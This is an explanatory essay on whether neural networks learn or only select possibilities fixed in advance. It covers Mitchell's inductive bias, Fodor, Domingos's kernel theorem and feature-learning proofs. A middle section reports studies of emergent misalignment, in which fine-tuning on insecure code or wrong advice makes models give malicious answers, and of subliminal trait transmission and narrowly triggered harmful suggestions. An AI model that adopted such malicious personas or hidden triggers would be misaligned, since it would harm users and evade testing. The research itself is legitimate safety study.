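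The argument so far is sound, but it does not show that training must find the rule. The training loss measures only prediction error and does not penalise the use of many parameters. Any pressure towards short rules has to come from elsewhere, such as the size of the network, weight decay or a tendency of gradient descent to favour simple solutions. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training data, as the one trained on shuffled digit labels did. Hinton's network had 576 connections for 100 facts, so a shortage of parameters cannot fully explain why it formed general features.

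A short rule may also be the wrong one. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, "look for grass" is a shorter rule than any description of a cow. Freeborn gives texture and background as typical shortcuts and concludes that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. The argument gives a good reason to expect large language models to contain some general rules, but only experiments can show which ones.

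### Whether a model is "just" predicting

Critics often say that a language model is just predicting the next word or just multiplying matrices, and conclude that it cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The critic describes a system in simple, unflattering terms and infers that it lacks some ability, without showing that such a system could not have it. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, and a brain could not reason or understand because it is just neurons firing. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that developers build and train the models for next-token prediction, but argues that we cannot answer simple questions about their output from this fact alone.

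In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, by their general nature, could not explain how people recombine familiar parts of language unless the networks merely implemented a system of symbols and rules. Researchers later built a test called SCAN, which trains a network on commands such as "jump twice" and then tries it on new combinations. Early networks did poorly. Millière and Buckner report that many later ones, based on the same Transformer design as language models, achieved good to perfect scores, in some cases after researchers adjusted the design or the training data. The early failures therefore did not reflect a limit on all neural networks.

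A sound argument of this type needs evidence of a task that the method itself prevents a system from learning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) reports such a failure and attributes it to next-token training rather than to the Transformer design. It also cites work in which multi-step tasks that were otherwise impossible to learn became learnable once the training text spelled out the steps, so even here the limit depends on what the model trains on.

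Exposing the fallacy does not prove that models understand anything. Finding out whether they do requires examining what they produce, just as one has to listen to a piano to know whether it is producing harmony or noise.

### Conditions for understanding

Freeborn tries to state what a network would have to do to count as understanding something, without requiring consciousness or a human kind of mind. A system understands a property of some target, such as the shape of an orbit, if it meets four conditions:

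1. It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising cases.
3. Stable links connect parts of the model to parts of the target.
4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler understood more, because he could derive the positions from an ellipse. Isaac Newton understood still more, because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

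Freeborn proposes testing for memorisation by, for example, changing the lighting in a photograph and checking whether the answer stays the same. Kambhampati's renamed planning problems are the same kind of test.

In one of Freeborn's own experiments, a network with 4,481 parameters trained on 262,144 points in and around a doughnut shape. Each point came with a number that was negative inside the doughnut, zero on its surface and positive outside. No single point contains the information that a doughnut has one hole, yet the surface the network learned had exactly one. The network did not output the number of holes. A separate program drew the surface, and another step counted the holes. Freeborn treats this program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another, and whether the fourth condition is met depends on which it is.

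Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet the conditions, but that their understanding is "fractured". They rely on many fragments, each dependable in its own area, instead of a few principles that apply everywhere. This would explain why the same system can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one. Freeborn leaves language models for later work because one would have to ask first whether they understand language and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

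The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz reach a similar view of language models in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that training a model to predict text leads it to form features that group different inputs together, and that models can grasp concepts, facts about the world and some underlying principles. But they find that models run many mechanisms side by side and lack the human preference for a single explanation. Hinton noted a similar difference in 1986. He compared his network's search for useful features to a chemist's search for terms like "acid" and "base", but added that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a very large number of statistical "laws".

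## The view that learning only selects from possibilities fixed in advance

Hinton did not choose the features that his family-tree network formed, but by choosing the network he set the range of features that could form. Some critics conclude that learning is only search, because designers fix everything a network could ever compute before training starts, and training merely picks one of those possibilities. The possibilities are fixed in advance for every learning program, and one of the founders of machine learning based his theory on this.

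### Learning as a search through hypotheses

Tom Mitchell, who wrote the definition of learning that computer scientists quote most often, described learning from examples as a search in his 1982 paper "Generalization as Search". A learner has a language for stating rules, and the rules it can state form its hypothesis space. Each labelled example eliminates the rules that get it wrong. Mitchell's method kept track of only the most specific and the most general rules that still fitted the examples, rather than trying the rules one by one. This was enough because every other rule that fitted the examples lay between these two extremes.

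In an earlier paper, "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations" (1980), Mitchell argued that a learner cannot generalize from examples alone. It also needs a "bias", his word for any reason to prefer one rule to another apart from fit with the training examples. Without one, it can only repeat its examples.

Suppose a courier firm adds a surcharge to some parcels, and a program has to work out the rule from past bills. The program knows whether each parcel is heavy, whether it is fragile and whether it is going abroad. Three yes/no properties give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of parcel. A rule has to answer yes or no for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The bills cover six of the eight kinds, and only heavy, sturdy parcels going abroad carried a surcharge. Each kind on the bills halves the number of rules that still fit, which leaves 256 ÷ 2⁶ = 4. They give these answers for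 the two kinds that do not appear on any bill:

| Remaining rule: add a surcharge to | Light, sturdy, domestic | Heavy, fragile, abroad |
|---|---|---|
| heavy, sturdy parcels going abroad | no | no |
| all heavy parcels going abroad | no | yes |
| heavy, sturdy parcels going abroad, and light, sturdy domestic ones | yes | no |
| all heavy parcels going abroad, and light, sturdy domestic ones | yes | yes |

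For each unseen kind, two of the four rules give "yes" and two give "no", so a vote among them is tied. The bills can't be used to choose between the rules, since all four fit them perfectly. The same happens with any number of properties if the learner allows every possible rule, because for each surviving rule that gives "yes" for an unseen case, another gives "no" for that case and the same answer in every other case.

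Suppose the designer allows only rules whose conditions must all hold, such as "heavy and going abroad". There are 27 of these, because a rule can require, forbid or ignore each of the three properties. Only the rules in the top two rows of the table remain, and both give "no" for a light, sturdy domestic parcel, so the program can now classify a kind of parcel it has never seen. It still cannot classify heavy, fragile parcels going abroad unless the designer also makes it prefer rules with fewer conditions, which gives "yes".

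In this example, we can measure how much the designer and the data each contributed. Picking one rule out of 256 takes 8 bits of information. The restriction to 27 rules supplies about 3.2 bits, the preference for fewer conditions supplies 1, and the bills supply the other 3.8. So the designer contributed about 4.2 bits, slightly more than the data. The designer's share is far smaller with large networks, which can fit even shuffled labels.

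David Wolpert generalised the tie in 1996 with what is now called a no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible rule counts equally, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases outside the training data, which is 50% for the parcels. A year later, Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for search. Averaged over all possible problems, no search method beats trying things at random. Learning is still possible because parcels, handwriting and language have patterns, while almost all of the rules in the average have none. A bias helps when it suits the regularities in the world, and a designer can supply a suitable bias without knowing the answer.

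A bias can also be too narrow. "Heavy or fragile" is not among the 27 rules, so the program could not learn it from any number of bills. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed programs that extend their own language when it proves inadequate. Gordon and desJardins surveyed later work of this kind, and they treat a change of bias as another search, one level up. A critic can reply that the designer must then have fixed the range of possible biases.

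### Fodor's argument about concepts

Jerry Fodor made the same point about people. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that learning a concept means guessing what falls under it and testing the guess. To learn what "green" means, a child has to test the hypothesis that the word applies to green things, which requires already being able to think of things as green. So the child learns only the word. People can assemble complex concepts from simpler ones, but on this argument nobody can learn a basic one. Since few everyday concepts have exact definitions, Fodor later concluded that most of them are basic and therefore innate, notoriously including "carburettor". He allowed that experience can trigger an innate concept, but did not count triggering as learning.

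If this argument shows that networks do not learn, it also shows that children do not learn, so it cannot establish a difference between machines and people.

The psychologist Susan Carey answers Fodor in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) with an account of how children acquire the whole numbers. Infants can keep track of three or four objects and can roughly compare large quantities, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Toddlers first recite "one, two, three, four" as a rhyme. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that each further word in the rhyme means one more object, and they extend this to the rest of the list. On Carey's account, the memorised words are placeholders for meanings that the child cannot yet express. Lance Rips and colleagues objected that the child's evidence fits equally well with numbers that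 start again from one after some point. Their objection shows that the child needs a bias towards numbers that never repeat, but not that the child already had the concept of seven.

Another reply distinguishes what a system can represent from what it already represents. Amy Perfors and colleagues (2011), in a tutorial on models of children's learning, compare a learner to a typewriter. A typewriter's design lets it produce *The Tempest* but not a painting, yet the play is not inside the typewriter. Similarly, before training, Hinton's six person units were capable of encoding a person's generation, but they did not yet do so because their weights were random.

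Fodor's premise is also a poor description of gradient descent. Gradient descent adjusts a single setting of the parameters step by step, and nothing in this procedure has to represent the final result beforehand. Fodor could call this triggering, but then the disagreement is about which causes of a new ability count as learning.

Wolfram reaches a strong version of the selection view by experiment. Another of his random searches looked for a grid whose pattern would last exactly 50 steps. A person can solve this neatly by putting one cell with a different rule in the right place. The search usually missed this solution and found tangled arrangements that happened to last 50 steps, different ones on each run. Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to do what is needed, rather than building structured mechanisms. This is plausible for his grids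 but fits Hinton's network less well, since several of that network's units had a clear meaning.

### The comparison with brains

In "Direct Fit to Nature" (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argue that brains, like artificial networks, fit an enormous number of adjustable connections to an enormous number of experiences. If the experiences are dense and varied enough, interpolation works almost everywhere, without any knowledge of the underlying rules. They compare this process to evolution, which produces organisms suited to their surroundings without any model of why they are suited. They reject the contrast that sceptics often draw between a network's interpolation and human understanding.

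Face recognition fits this account. People see thousands of faces, recognise them effortlessly and cannot say how. They also do worse with faces from groups they have rarely met, as one would expect if they interpolate. The account is less convincing for mathematics or planning, where the suggestion is only that deliberate thought rests on a foundation of interpolation. Even so, a critic who says that interpolation is not learning would also have to say that people do not learn to recognise faces.

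### What designers choose and what they leave open

Developers of a language model make four main kinds of choice.

| Developers choose | Their choice leaves open |
|---|---|
| the architecture: how many layers there are, how large they are and how they connect | which of the possible computations the network will perform |
| the objective: what counts as an error | how the network reduces the error |
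| the data | what the network takes from them |
| further training, for example on model answers or on tasks that a program can check | how far the effects spread to other behaviour |

They also choose settings such as the step size. They do not write the parameter values or the features, although Pedro Domingos claims that these too are predefined.

The code, the data and the random starting values together fix the trained network in advance, apart from small differences between computers. The definition of pi fixes its billionth digit in the same sense, but the mathematicians who defined pi did not know that digit. The claim that designers supplied a network's abilities is much stronger than the claim that those abilities followed from what the designers did. Three experiments with language models show the difference between the two claims.

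### A city that no document names

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can work out a fact that no training text states. They gave names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on 25,225 examples that gave only distances and compass directions between the disguised cities and known ones. In each example, the known city was at least 2,000 km from the disguised one, so the model could not identify a city from a close neighbour.

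One distance puts City 50337 somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second distance usually narrows the location to two points, and a third picks out one of them, so the examples imply the location only in combination. Ten fine-tuned versions of the model correctly identified the city behind a disguised name 56% of the time on average. The model also gave a probability of 57% to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The fine-tuning had included no questions of either kind, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

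GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead, so the model probably did not recall the distances and solve the puzzle on the spot. In another experiment, they trained models on individual tosses of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The researchers could tell from the models' probabilities which coin each had trained on in 22 of 24 cases. Other results were weaker, and Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

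Owain Evans, who worked on all three experiments, describes a follow-up in the 2026 podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (80,000 Hours). His group fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal facts, such as a liking for Wagner, that were each true of many people but together fit only Adolf Hitler. The training data left out his name and politics, yet the model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views.

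### Insecure code and general malice

Jan Betley and colleagues, in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and explained why. "Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace" (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found malicious answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

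In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had asked for, say for a computer security class, mostly had none either. The change therefore depended on the model giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it and might not notice, not on the flaws alone. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that experts in a survey failed to predict the result.

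In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also worked, although a reward is only a number, with far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that so little information is enough because the training draws on something already present in the model. When they took a model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on 200 harmless examples, the misbehaviour was suppressed.

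Betley's examples fit two rules, to write insecure code or to be malicious in general, just as the courier's bills fitted several. Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn the narrow rule if training also penalises changes in its other behaviour. Without that penalty, the model learns the general rule, which fits the examples better and survives disturbances better. Evans's explanation is that an assistant who is malicious about code and kind about everything else would be a very odd character, whereas thoroughly bad characters are common in the text from which models first learn. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts such a shift between characters but argues that the model's ability to portray distinct characters also deteriorates. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the misbehaviour to the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion cannot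 fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues found just as much misbehaviour after fine-tuning a model that had never had safety training.

The best evidence for the selection view comes from Nadaf, who examined a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf compared the model's internal activity when prompts described the speaker as reckless or as careful, and found similar differences across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced malicious answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced them up to 45.4% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have drawn on something the model already contained. But the model had learned it in earlier training, and blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to teach.

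The size of the effect varies widely. In Nadaf's model, training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching produced at least as many malicious answers as training on unrequested insecure code, which reverses Betley's result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rates depend on the data, the model and the training method, and the effect can also come and go during a single training run. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), some researchers object that companies don't train their models on narrow data alone. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had also seen the misbehaviour spread in a setup much closer to its normal training, where a model learned to cheat on some coding tasks.

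### Traits passed on through numbers

In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time.

This worked well when teacher and student came from the same original model, but not when one was a GPT model and the other a Llama model from Meta. If the numbers had contained a coded reference to owls, Llama should have picked it up too, since its training text was similar.

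A simplified version of a proof by Cloud and colleagues shows why the common origin matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change *d* in its parameters. This changes its outputs by about *Jd*, where *J* is the table of slopes that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. The student starts as the original model, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by *Jd*. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

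step size × *JᵀJd*,

where *Jᵀ* is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, one multiplies it by *d*, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is the step size times the squared length of *Jd*, which is never negative. Whatever the outputs are about, then, a small enough step cannot take the student away from the teacher, and it takes the student closer unless their outputs already agree. A student with a different origin has a different *J*, and the argument fails.

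Real training takes thousands of steps, and the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models whose fine-tuning they could control. LoRA saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. Traits passed on only when this addition was neither too small nor too large, and not when the researchers trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. When the test used the same standard introduction as the fine-tuning, one student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without that introduction, the figure never exceeded about 13%. These findings make accidental transmission look less likely in practice, but they do not revive the idea that the numbers contained a readable message.

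### Whether these are only correlations in the data

A sceptic can correctly say that the results of all three experiments depend on correlations. Distances correlate with locations, sabotage correlates with cruelty in human writing, and the teacher's numbers correlate with its other outputs. Someone who counts discovering correlations as learning can accept this.

The experiments are harder to reconcile with the claim that designers supplied the results. In the hidden city experiment, people did supply the answer in a sense, since they knew the city and chose distances that implied it. In the insecure code experiment, the fine-tuning data was consistent with two rules, and a preference that no designer had chosen determined which one the model learned. The number sequences fit the claim least well, because their correlation with owls exists only relative to one family of networks and could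 not be found by studying the numbers alone.

### Whether reading the code and the data is enough

If a network only returned what people put into it, reviewers could in principle learn what it will do by reading its code and data, and make it safe by deleting whatever is dangerous. If training also produces rules that nobody wrote down, they have to examine the trained network as well. Wolfram's version of the selection view leads to the same conclusion, because he thinks there is generally no shortcut for predicting what such computations do.

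Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well forecasters can predict the effects of fine-tuning by reading the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, increased. Forecasters then predicted these increases from the data and a description of the model. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case with an increase than to one without, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that combined an AI's reading of the data with statistics from earlier fine-tuning runs scored 0.80, even for stronger models and unfamiliar data. The data therefore contain useful warnings, but forecasters also need to know what effects similar data had in earlier runs. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with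 multiple-choice questions, and it is unclear whether removing the examples their system flagged improves a model's behaviour in open conversation.

Another approach is to calculate how training on an example would change the network's parameters. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, did this for Betley's insecure code and closely matching secure code, then compared the changes with those that training on malicious answers would cause. The insecure example's change was closer to the malicious one than the secure example's was 60% of the time in one model and 87% of the time in another, although neither kind of example mentions anything malicious. The researchers used models that had already gone wrong, so they were explaining a failure rather than predicting one. They then applied the method to a public collection of 939,343 training examples and removed the fifth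 that pointed most strongly towards unsafe answers. Models trained on the remainder were harder to trick into giving harmful answers. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which few reviewers would have thought dangerous.

Some of the spread follows a regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, 2026) trained five models on unsafe medical advice, then asked them about do-it-yourself repairs. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rate of unsafe answers about repairs rose in a nearly straight line with the rate for medicine, and the line was almost the same for all five models. Developers who know the line can estimate how far a bad habit will spread to another subject, but only after training the model and measuring the habit.

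Testing a trained model can also miss harmful behavior. In a further experiment that Evans described to 80,000 Hours, a model was trained on ordinary recipes mixed with a few fish and seafood recipes that contained poison. It suggested freelance work when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Testers who had not seen the recipes would have had little reason to ask about that industry.

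## Whether training creates features or uses given ones

Some sceptics say that a network's design fixes both its features and the range of things it could compute, so training creates nothing. The most precise argument for this rests on a theorem by Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), he proved that a network trained in very small steps gives the same answers as a weighted sum of comparisons with its training examples.

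### Domingos's theorem

A kernel machine is a predictor that compares a new input x with every stored example and adds up the results:

prediction for x = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples, and K is a similarity function known as the kernel. Training sets the weights a₁, a₂ and so on, and the constant b. If the task is to estimate a flat's rent, for example, K might be large for flats in the same street and shrink towards zero with distance, so that the rents of nearby flats affect the estimate most. People often choose K before training. Domingos describes kernel machines as simply memorising the data and matching new cases to it.

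The theorem uses a particular similarity function, the path kernel. Like the loss, the network's output y(x) for an input x has a gradient, ∇y(x), which lists how steeply the output changes with each parameter. Two inputs are similar at a given moment if the same small changes to the parameters would push both outputs the same way. The dot product measures this: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The path kernel adds up these dot products over the whole of training:

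K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

The integral is taken along the parameters' path from their starting values to their final ones. Inputs that look very different can be close in this sense. For example, Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave may lie far apart but have similar gradients.

The proof needs only the chain rule of calculus. Write L for the loss and yᵢ for the network's output on training example i.

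1. When the steps are tiny, training is a smooth movement in which each parameter w changes at the rate −∂L/∂w.
2. The output for a new input x changes because the parameters do. Its rate of change is the sum, over all parameters, of ∂y/∂w × (−∂L/∂w).
3. The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs on the training examples. So ∂L/∂w is the sum, over all examples, of L′ᵢ × ∂yᵢ/∂w, where L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as yᵢ rises.
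4. Put this into step 2 and collect the terms for each example. The output for x changes at the rate −Σ L′ᵢ × ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ). Each example pushes the new output in proportion to its own current error and its current similarity to x.
5. Add up these pushes from the start of training to the end. The final output is the initial output minus the sum over all examples of ∫ L′ᵢ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt.
6. Multiply and divide each example's term by its path kernel K(x, xᵢ). The result has the form of a kernel machine, in which b is the initial output and aᵢ is minus the average of L′ᵢ, weighted by similarity to x.

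Domingos concludes that the parameters are a superposition of the training examples. He also doubts the common view that deep learning discovers new ways of representing data. In his account, the features are the gradients of a function that people defined beforehand, and "all that gradient descent does is select features from this space".

### The weights and the similarity function

Domingos's first remark on the theorem is that the weights in an ordinary kernel machine stay the same for every new input, while those in his formula depend on the input x, because step 6 averages each example's errors according to its similarity to x. If the weights could vary freely with x, any function could be written as such a sum, so writing a network this way would show nothing about it. Domingos's weights are not free, because they come from errors during training, but *Can neural networks extrapolate?*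 (2022), a discussion of the theorem, calls their dependence on x "difficult to interpret". It notes that the exact kernel machine is the network's rate of change at each moment, as in step 4.

Later work has largely repaired this defect for classifiers. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found that the training steps developers use depart from the smooth path enough to cause significant errors in the earlier formulas. They derived a version that is exact for steps of ordinary size, in which the network after N steps equals a sum of N kernel machines, one for each step. For classifiers trained with the usual loss, the N machines merge into one, and its weights do not depend on the new input, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every input. A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each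 possible next token, so the objection about weights is not enough to refute the sceptic.

The similarity function is a bigger problem for Domingos's conclusion, because training shapes it. Suppose, for example, that a model with three parameters estimates how much more or less than average a parcel costs to send. Its inputs are x₁, which is 1 for a heavy parcel and −1 for a light one, and x₂, which is 1 for a red parcel and −1 for a blue one. Its output is v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), where v, u₁ and u₂ are the parameters. Heavy parcels cost €2 more than average and light ones €2 less, and colour makes no difference.

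Before training, v is 1 and both u's are 0. The dot product of the gradients for a heavy red parcel and a heavy blue one is then 0, and so is the one for a heavy red parcel and a light red one. By this measure, sharing a weight and sharing a colour count equally. Training the model in tiny steps on the four kinds of parcel until the error vanishes brings the parameters to about v = 1.60, u₁ = 1.25 and u₂ = 0. The similarity of the two heavy parcels rises to about 1.56, and that of the two red ones falls to about −1.56. The designer supplied a formula in which either property could matter, and the prices determined which one did.

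Domingos is therefore right that the space of possible gradients exists before training. But the gradients that appear in the sum depend on the path the parameters take, which depends on the data. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026), who are sympathetic to his reading, extend the theorem to the random batches and variants of gradient descent that developers use. Their extension covers only the average output, with a small error, and only networks whose functions have no sharp corners. They describe a trained network as a "feature-space memory" that retrieves and combines what it has stored. But they also say that the similarity function depends on the data and changes during training, and in their experiments it came to group inputs by class.

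### What remains of "it only memorises and matches"

Part of the claim still holds, because steps 1 and 3 imply that the final parameters equal the initial ones plus a contribution from each training example. In that sense, the parameters contain the examples. The formula also gives researchers a principled way to investigate which examples raised or lowered an answer.

However, the sum describes how training led to the network's answer, not how the finished network computes it. Evaluating the sum directly would require every training example and a record of the parameters throughout training, but the finished network needs neither. Domingos points out that the network's storage and running time do not grow with the number of examples, because it never goes through them one by one.

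The theorem also covers the line that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, which illustrates the difference. If one copy is trained on the temperatures 0, 10, 20 and so on, and another on 5, 15, 25 and so on, both end up with the same slope and intercept and give identical answers. The theorem attributes those answers to two entirely different sets of examples, but the two programs are identical, so they can't be looking up different things.

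A model that can be written in kernel form can also work far from its training data. Domingos suggests that the kernel form explains why networks often fail on inputs far from their training examples, as kernel methods tend to do. That is plausible for similarity functions that fade with distance, like the one for rents. But for a straight line, the path kernel is essentially the product of the two inputs, which grows with distance, and the temperature line still works far beyond its training data.

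The theorem also applies equally to the network that memorised shuffled digit labels and to the one that learned to read digits, so it can't show that networks in general memorise rather than learn.

### When the similarities really are fixed

Domingos's conclusion is literally true in one special case. If the layers are extremely wide and the starting values suitable, each parameter has to move only a tiny distance to fit the data, and the gradients barely change during training. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. The network's design and random starting values determine the fixed similarity function, called the neural tangent kernel, before the network receives any data. Training then only sets how much weight each of the given features gets.

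If ordinary networks worked like this, they should do no better than their kernels. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) cites a comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The kernel's test accuracy was more than 20% below that of a well-trained deep network. This is strong evidence that something useful happens outside the kernel regime, though it doesn't identify what.

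Damian and colleagues then proved that learned features can be the reason. In their problem, each input is a list of d random numbers, and the right answer is a polynomial of degree p in only r weighted sums of those numbers. For example, a machine's wear might follow a cubic formula in two weighted sums of its 100 sensor readings, where the learner does not know which two sums matter.

A network in the kernel regime needs about dᵖ examples. There are about dᵖ independent polynomials of that degree in d variables, and a similarity function chosen in advance has no reason to favour the few that matter. A network that learns features needs about d²r + d·rᵖ. With 100 sensors, two relevant sums and a cubic formula, these come to the following, leaving out constant factors:

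| | Formula | Examples for d = 100, p = 3, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | dᵖ | 1,000,000 |
| Learned features | d²r + d·rᵖ | 20,800 |

The training procedure has two stages. After subtracting any straight-line trend from the answers, the first stage takes a single large step of gradient descent on the first layer. That layer's weights start in random directions, and the step turns them towards the combinations that affect the answer. The second stage freezes those weights and trains only the output layer, on a problem that now has two dimensions instead of a hundred.

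The features are also useful for other tasks. If a second polynomial depends on the same two combinations, retraining the output layer takes on the order of rᵖ examples, which is 8 in this case, however many sensors there are. In the kernel regime, training on the first task leaves the features unchanged, so it doesn't help with the second in this way. Reusing features is hard to describe as matching against stored answers, because the second task has different answers.

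The proof assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve and that every relevant combination shows up in the polynomial's average curvature, because the first step relies on that curvature. Damian and colleagues show that without the second condition, some polynomials depend on a single combination but give gradient descent too weak a signal to find it efficiently. So feature learning depends on the problem providing a usable signal early in training.

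None of this contradicts the kernel formulas, because the network that learned the two combinations still equals a sum of comparisons with its training examples. The million-example requirement applies only to comparisons chosen before seeing the data.

### An advantage for every kind of input

A sceptic could object that the result depends partly on the bell curve, since proofs of this type had always assumed one particular distribution of inputs. Vitaly Feldman, Pritish Kamath and Nathan Srebro asked at a learning theory conference in the summer of 2026 whether a natural network could have an advantage over fixed features if it had to succeed whatever the distribution of inputs.

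In September, *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) partly answered this question by identifying a class of problems on which an algorithm that uses only averages over the training data beats every fixed set of features under all distributions. But the algorithm was purpose-built, not a neural network. A month later, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proved that a two-layer network trained with gradients learns the same class.

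The problems resemble working out an institution's admission rule from its past decisions. The institution has m departments, each of which records m² yes/no facts about an applicant. Each department also has a checklist that may require some facts to be true and others false. The institution admits anyone who satisfies at least one complete checklist.

If the features are chosen in advance and only their weights change from rule to rule, covering every possible rule takes at least 2^(cm) features, for some positive constant c. The network's training time also grows exponentially, but its exponent grows only like m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Making m 1,000 times larger therefore multiplies the exponent by 1,000 for fixed features and by roughly 100 for the network.

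The proof also shows that one noisy training step turns some hidden units into counters. Each counter is tied to a small group of admitted applicants, and it counts how many of a new applicant's answers nobody in that group gave. A low count suggests that the new applicant may satisfy the same checklist. These features come from particular training examples and so retain a little memory of them, but they measure a property that the designer never specified.

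Barzilai's result shows that such an advantage can exist, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the advantage is in practice. The class of problems comes from earlier work on mathematical lower bounds, not from an application. The network has a separate block of units for each department, so the designer has to know how the facts divide up. Unlike the training of a language model, training here takes a single step on the hidden layer and then adjusts only the output layer. The proof guarantees the gain only for large enough problems. The gain is also in computation, so a learner with unlimited computing time could search through all the checklists directly.

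### A fixed comparison rule in search

Embedding-based search mixes learned and fixed parts. Training usually produces the embeddings, but the rule for comparing them, such as cosine similarity, is fixed. The system must also compute each document's embedding, a list of numbers, before it receives a query.

This limits which combinations of documents a search can return. Suppose four documents lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, a query can be any point on the line, and the search returns the two nearest documents. It can return only 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, which are three of the six pairs. In a plane, all six pairs can be returned if three documents are at the corners of a triangle and the fourth is in the middle.

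Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out a general limit. Suppose that each embedding has d numbers and length 1, and that the right documents must beat all the others by a score gap of at least 2γ. If the system can return every possible set of k documents out of n, then

number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ.

To see why, draw each query as a point at distance 1 from a centre. Queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, because otherwise one of them would fail to keep the required gap. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing the volumes gives the formula. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, an embedding needs at least this many numbers:

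| Size of the sets | One million documents | One billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 17 |
| 10 | 52 | 81 |
| 100 | 425 | 713 |
| 1,000 | 3,296 | 6,177 |

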